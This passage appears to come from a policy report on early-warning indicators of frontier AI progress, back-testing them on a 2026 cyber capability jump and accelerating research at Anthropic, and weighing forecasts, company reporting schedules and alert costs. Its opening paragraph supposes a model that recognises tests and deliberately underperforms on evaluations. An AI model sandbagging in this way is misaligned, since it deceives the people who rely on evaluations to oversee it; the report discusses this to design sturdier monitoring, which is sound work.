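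Indicators can also fail together without sharing any data. A model that recognises tests and deliberately does badly would lower its score on every evaluation. A record of what the developer's agents did in real work would be less vulnerable to this, so it complements an evaluation better than a second evaluation does.

### Back-testing on the cyber jump

A back-test applies a set of indicators to past events, using only the information available at the time. The first case is the jump in cyber capability in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack.

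| Indicator family | Did it move before April? | Could a government have seen it then? |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and investment | They kept growing, with no sign of a jump in cyber ability | Yes |
| Training compute | Unknown | No, because developers did not publish figures for the leading models |
| Precursor tests | Yes; Claude Opus 4.6, from February, averaged 16 of the 32 steps | Yes, through AISI |
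| Length of cyber tasks | Yes; by February, AISI's estimate of the doubling time had fallen from 8 months to 4.7 | Yes |
| General capability indices | Fast growth since 2024, but no separate cyber signal | Yes |
| AI research automation | Possibly | Very little of it |
| Incidents | No earlier case is known | No; Anthropic disclosed the April cases on 30 July |
| Adoption | No visible connection | Yes |
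| Spread to open-weight models | No, because they follow closed models | Yes |

Precursor tests and the length of cyber tasks would have given about two months' warning, which is enough time to alert network operators but far too little for a response that takes ten months. The two indicators use different tasks, but both come from the same tester and cover many of the same models, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent signals. OpenAI's decision in February to treat one of its models as High in cybersecurity was a more independent sign because it came from a different company.

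Governments reacted publicly only in June, about four months after the first signals. The intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand then told business and political leaders to act at once because they expected AI to transform cyberattacks within months, according to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*. In this case, more of the delay came after the measurement than during it.

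### Back-testing on research at Anthropic

The second case is the acceleration of research at Anthropic, which METR dates from October 2025.

| Indicator family | Did it move? | When could a government have seen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, chips and training compute | Not in a way that explains the acceleration, according to METR | Construction at any time; the company's division of compute never |
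| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Yes, in April 2026, but a single jump would look the same | April |
| Public capability indices | Epoch AI's index showed no recent speed-up as of August | At any time |
| AI research automation | Yes; Anthropic's own index grew faster, and the share of research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26% | Mostly from September |
| Incidents | No clear connection | From July |
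| Revenue and investment | Revenue growth rose in the second quarter and slowed in the third | October, in the prospectus |
| Adoption | No visible connection | At any time |
| Spread to open-weight models | Only indirectly, through a shorter lag on cyber tasks | Mid-2026 |

Only the research automation data gave a clear signal, and most of it was held inside Anthropic. Epoch AI's public index would have been falsely reassuring. IFP pointed out in August that it showed no recent speed-up, while Anthropic's own benchmarks already placed the Mythos models on a higher trend line. Anthropic's public risk report from the same month was not much better. METR, which also read the private version, found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

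The first of Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training in July. A government with regular access to internal scores could have used that model's score to help judge whether Mythos was a single jump or part of a lasting acceleration. The public had to wait until 5 November for METR's estimate. Access would have given the government this evidence about three months earlier, although one model's score would not have settled the question.

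Both back-tests suffer from hindsight. Claude Opus 4.6 would have triggered the first alert level proposed above for cyberattacks, half the steps of a realistic attack, but anyone who sets that level today already knows this. Signals that led to nothing are also easy to forget. In biology, AI had overtaken PhD-level researchers on written tests by the end of 2025, and no AI-enabled biological attack has become public since. Including biology in the back-test would make precursor tests look less reliable. Even an indicator that caught two events out of two could have a true catch rate as low as 16%. An agency should write down its indicators and alert levels now, keep them unchanged for a year, and count every signal, including those not followed by an event.

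### Forecasts as a yardstick for surprise

Expert forecasts can show whether AI is progressing faster than informed people expected. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) for this purpose. According to Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, the panel asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) what will happen in six months, one year and five years. The questions cover test scores and practical matters, such as whether companies will report that AI has slowed their hiring.

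The panel forecast a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems, but a model scored 33%. The comparison is not exact because the model's score came from an earlier set of problems. Still, a result more than twice the forecast is a reason to check whether the panel's other forecasts are too low.

A single surprise can easily be due to chance, so an agency should count surprises across many questions. Suppose that for each of ten questions, the panel names a value it thinks the result has a 10% chance of exceeding. If the panel is well calibrated and the questions are independent, four or more results will exceed those values only about 1% of the time. But the questions are never fully independent, because one unusually strong model can beat the forecasts on several tests at once.

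Repeated surprises may also mean that the forecasters are too cautious. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems. The AI experts' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters kept guessing too low. An agency should therefore compare each surprise with the panel's usual error.

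When results repeatedly exceed the forecasts, the government should recheck its assumed doubling times and lower the alert levels if necessary. Surprise is a poor reason to restrict a model, because an unexpected result may not be dangerous. Forecasts should not count as a second independent signal, because forecasters look at the same benchmarks as everyone else.

### What companies should report, and how often

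Most of the proposals for better monitoring would have companies disclose more about their internal models. The proposals differ on how often, to whom and whether the law should require it.

| Proposal | What companies would report | How often | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra of METR | Best internal scores; share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews | For example, every three months | The public |
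| IFP | Capabilities, research automation, risk management, incidents and the rules models are meant to follow | No fixed interval for most items | Mostly the public |
| FRONTIER Act, a US bill | Summaries of risks from internal models; serious incidents | Periodically; within 72 hours for incidents | The Commerce Department |
| Sarma and colleagues, for RAND | AI's share of research, results of risk evaluations, use of agents in critical work | In real time where possible | Companies first, regulators later |

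Cotra's proposal, which Mogensen and Stockton summarise, would require companies to publish their best internal scores on fixed dates, so that they could not choose when to report them. Companies usually announce scores when they release a model, so a company could secretly stay far ahead of its competitors while releasing products only slightly better than theirs.

Three months is close to the right interval for measuring capabilities. If a capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly readings, 1.7-fold between quarterly ones and 1.2-fold between monthly ones. At that rate, an agency that wants to keep growth between readings below 50% needs a reading about every ten weeks. Quarterly readings are enough for data centres, which take more than a year to build, and a yearly survey is enough for adoption.

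With only a fixed reporting schedule, a model that finishes training the day after a report would go unreported for three months, so companies should also notify the agency within days of finishing a large training run. Notifications alone would be easy to delay, since a developer can always claim that a model isn't finished, but the next scheduled report would include the model's score anyway.

IFP wants most technical metrics to be public but recommends against a legal duty to publish them. It would reserve legal requirements for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how models should behave. This would keep the law narrow, but coverage would probably be poor, because companies have the least reason to volunteer figures that would alarm the government. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes current information on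 research automation as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases.

The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues calls for dashboards of leading indicators and warns that yearly assessments will be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. It compares the task to quantitative finance, where analysts combine many fast-moving signals rather than rely on a single model. The comparison is limited because an agency has only a few events to test its models against, whereas financial analysts have thousands of trading days. A dashboard with dozens of figures would also produce the constant false alarms described at the start, unless only a few of its indicators could trigger an alert.

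Mandatory incident reporting may be the easiest of these measures to pass. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (Wiblin) lists it among the measures that large majorities of both American parties may support. President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and Congress needs 67 senators and 290 representatives to override his veto. The new Congress has at least 56 Democratic senators and 250 Democratic representatives, so up to 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

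### What reporting and alerts cost

The burden of reporting depends on how thoroughly someone checks the figures. METR's study of Anthropic took two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. Repeating it every quarter at five developers would take about 11 people, plus the time of the developers' own researchers. The American testing centre could afford this with the 184 staff and $84 million a year that IFP recommends, but could hardly do so on its present budget of $10 million. A cheaper system could collect a few standard figures every quarter and send in a team only when a figure crossed an alert level.

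Secrecy is harder to deal with, as Anthropic's redactions showed. IFP considers the risk of helping competitors manageable for general technical metrics, because it thinks most frontier companies already understand them. It would keep some recent breakthroughs confidential. Cotra is sceptical of leaving the data to a government agency, arguing that a small agency with few technical staff would struggle to interpret it quickly or convince anyone else of the danger. METR's experience supports her point about interpretation, since it reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings. Publishing industry averages would not solve the secrecy problem either, because there are so few frontier companies that outsiders could guess which figures belonged to which company.

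A reasonable compromise is to publish each company's best internal scores every quarter and share the details in confidence with the agency and a few outside experts who can challenge its interpretation. The published scores would still show competitors who was ahead. Companies already reveal much of that when they release models, so the additional harm is probably small compared with the benefit of earlier warning.

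False alarms can also make officials and companies take later alerts less seriously. An agency can limit this damage by stating the expected false alarm rate in advance and keeping its first response small. It should also report afterwards what each signal turned out to mean, as a weather service does with its storm warnings.

An alert that nobody has to act on may be the most wasteful kind, since a government pays for the measurement and gets no protection. The American response to Mythos came close to this. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes how the government forced Anthropic to take down two models on 12 June over a weakness that the company considered narrow. Access returned on 30 June after an agreement. Hersman calls this a "pickup game" in which both sides invented the rules as they went along. If they had agreed on alert levels and responses beforehand, they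 could have spent those weeks discussing the evidence.

At the other extreme, a government could tie an indicator directly to a legal limit. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) proposes that companies devote minimum shares of their compute to outside customers and to safety research, for example 70% and 25%. The government would adjust these shares based on measured capabilities, perhaps using the Epoch Capabilities Index with some private benchmarks added. Such a rule guarantees a response, but it also gives companies a strong reason to submit a weakened model for testing. Auditors inside the company would therefore need to check that the model they test is the one its researchers use.
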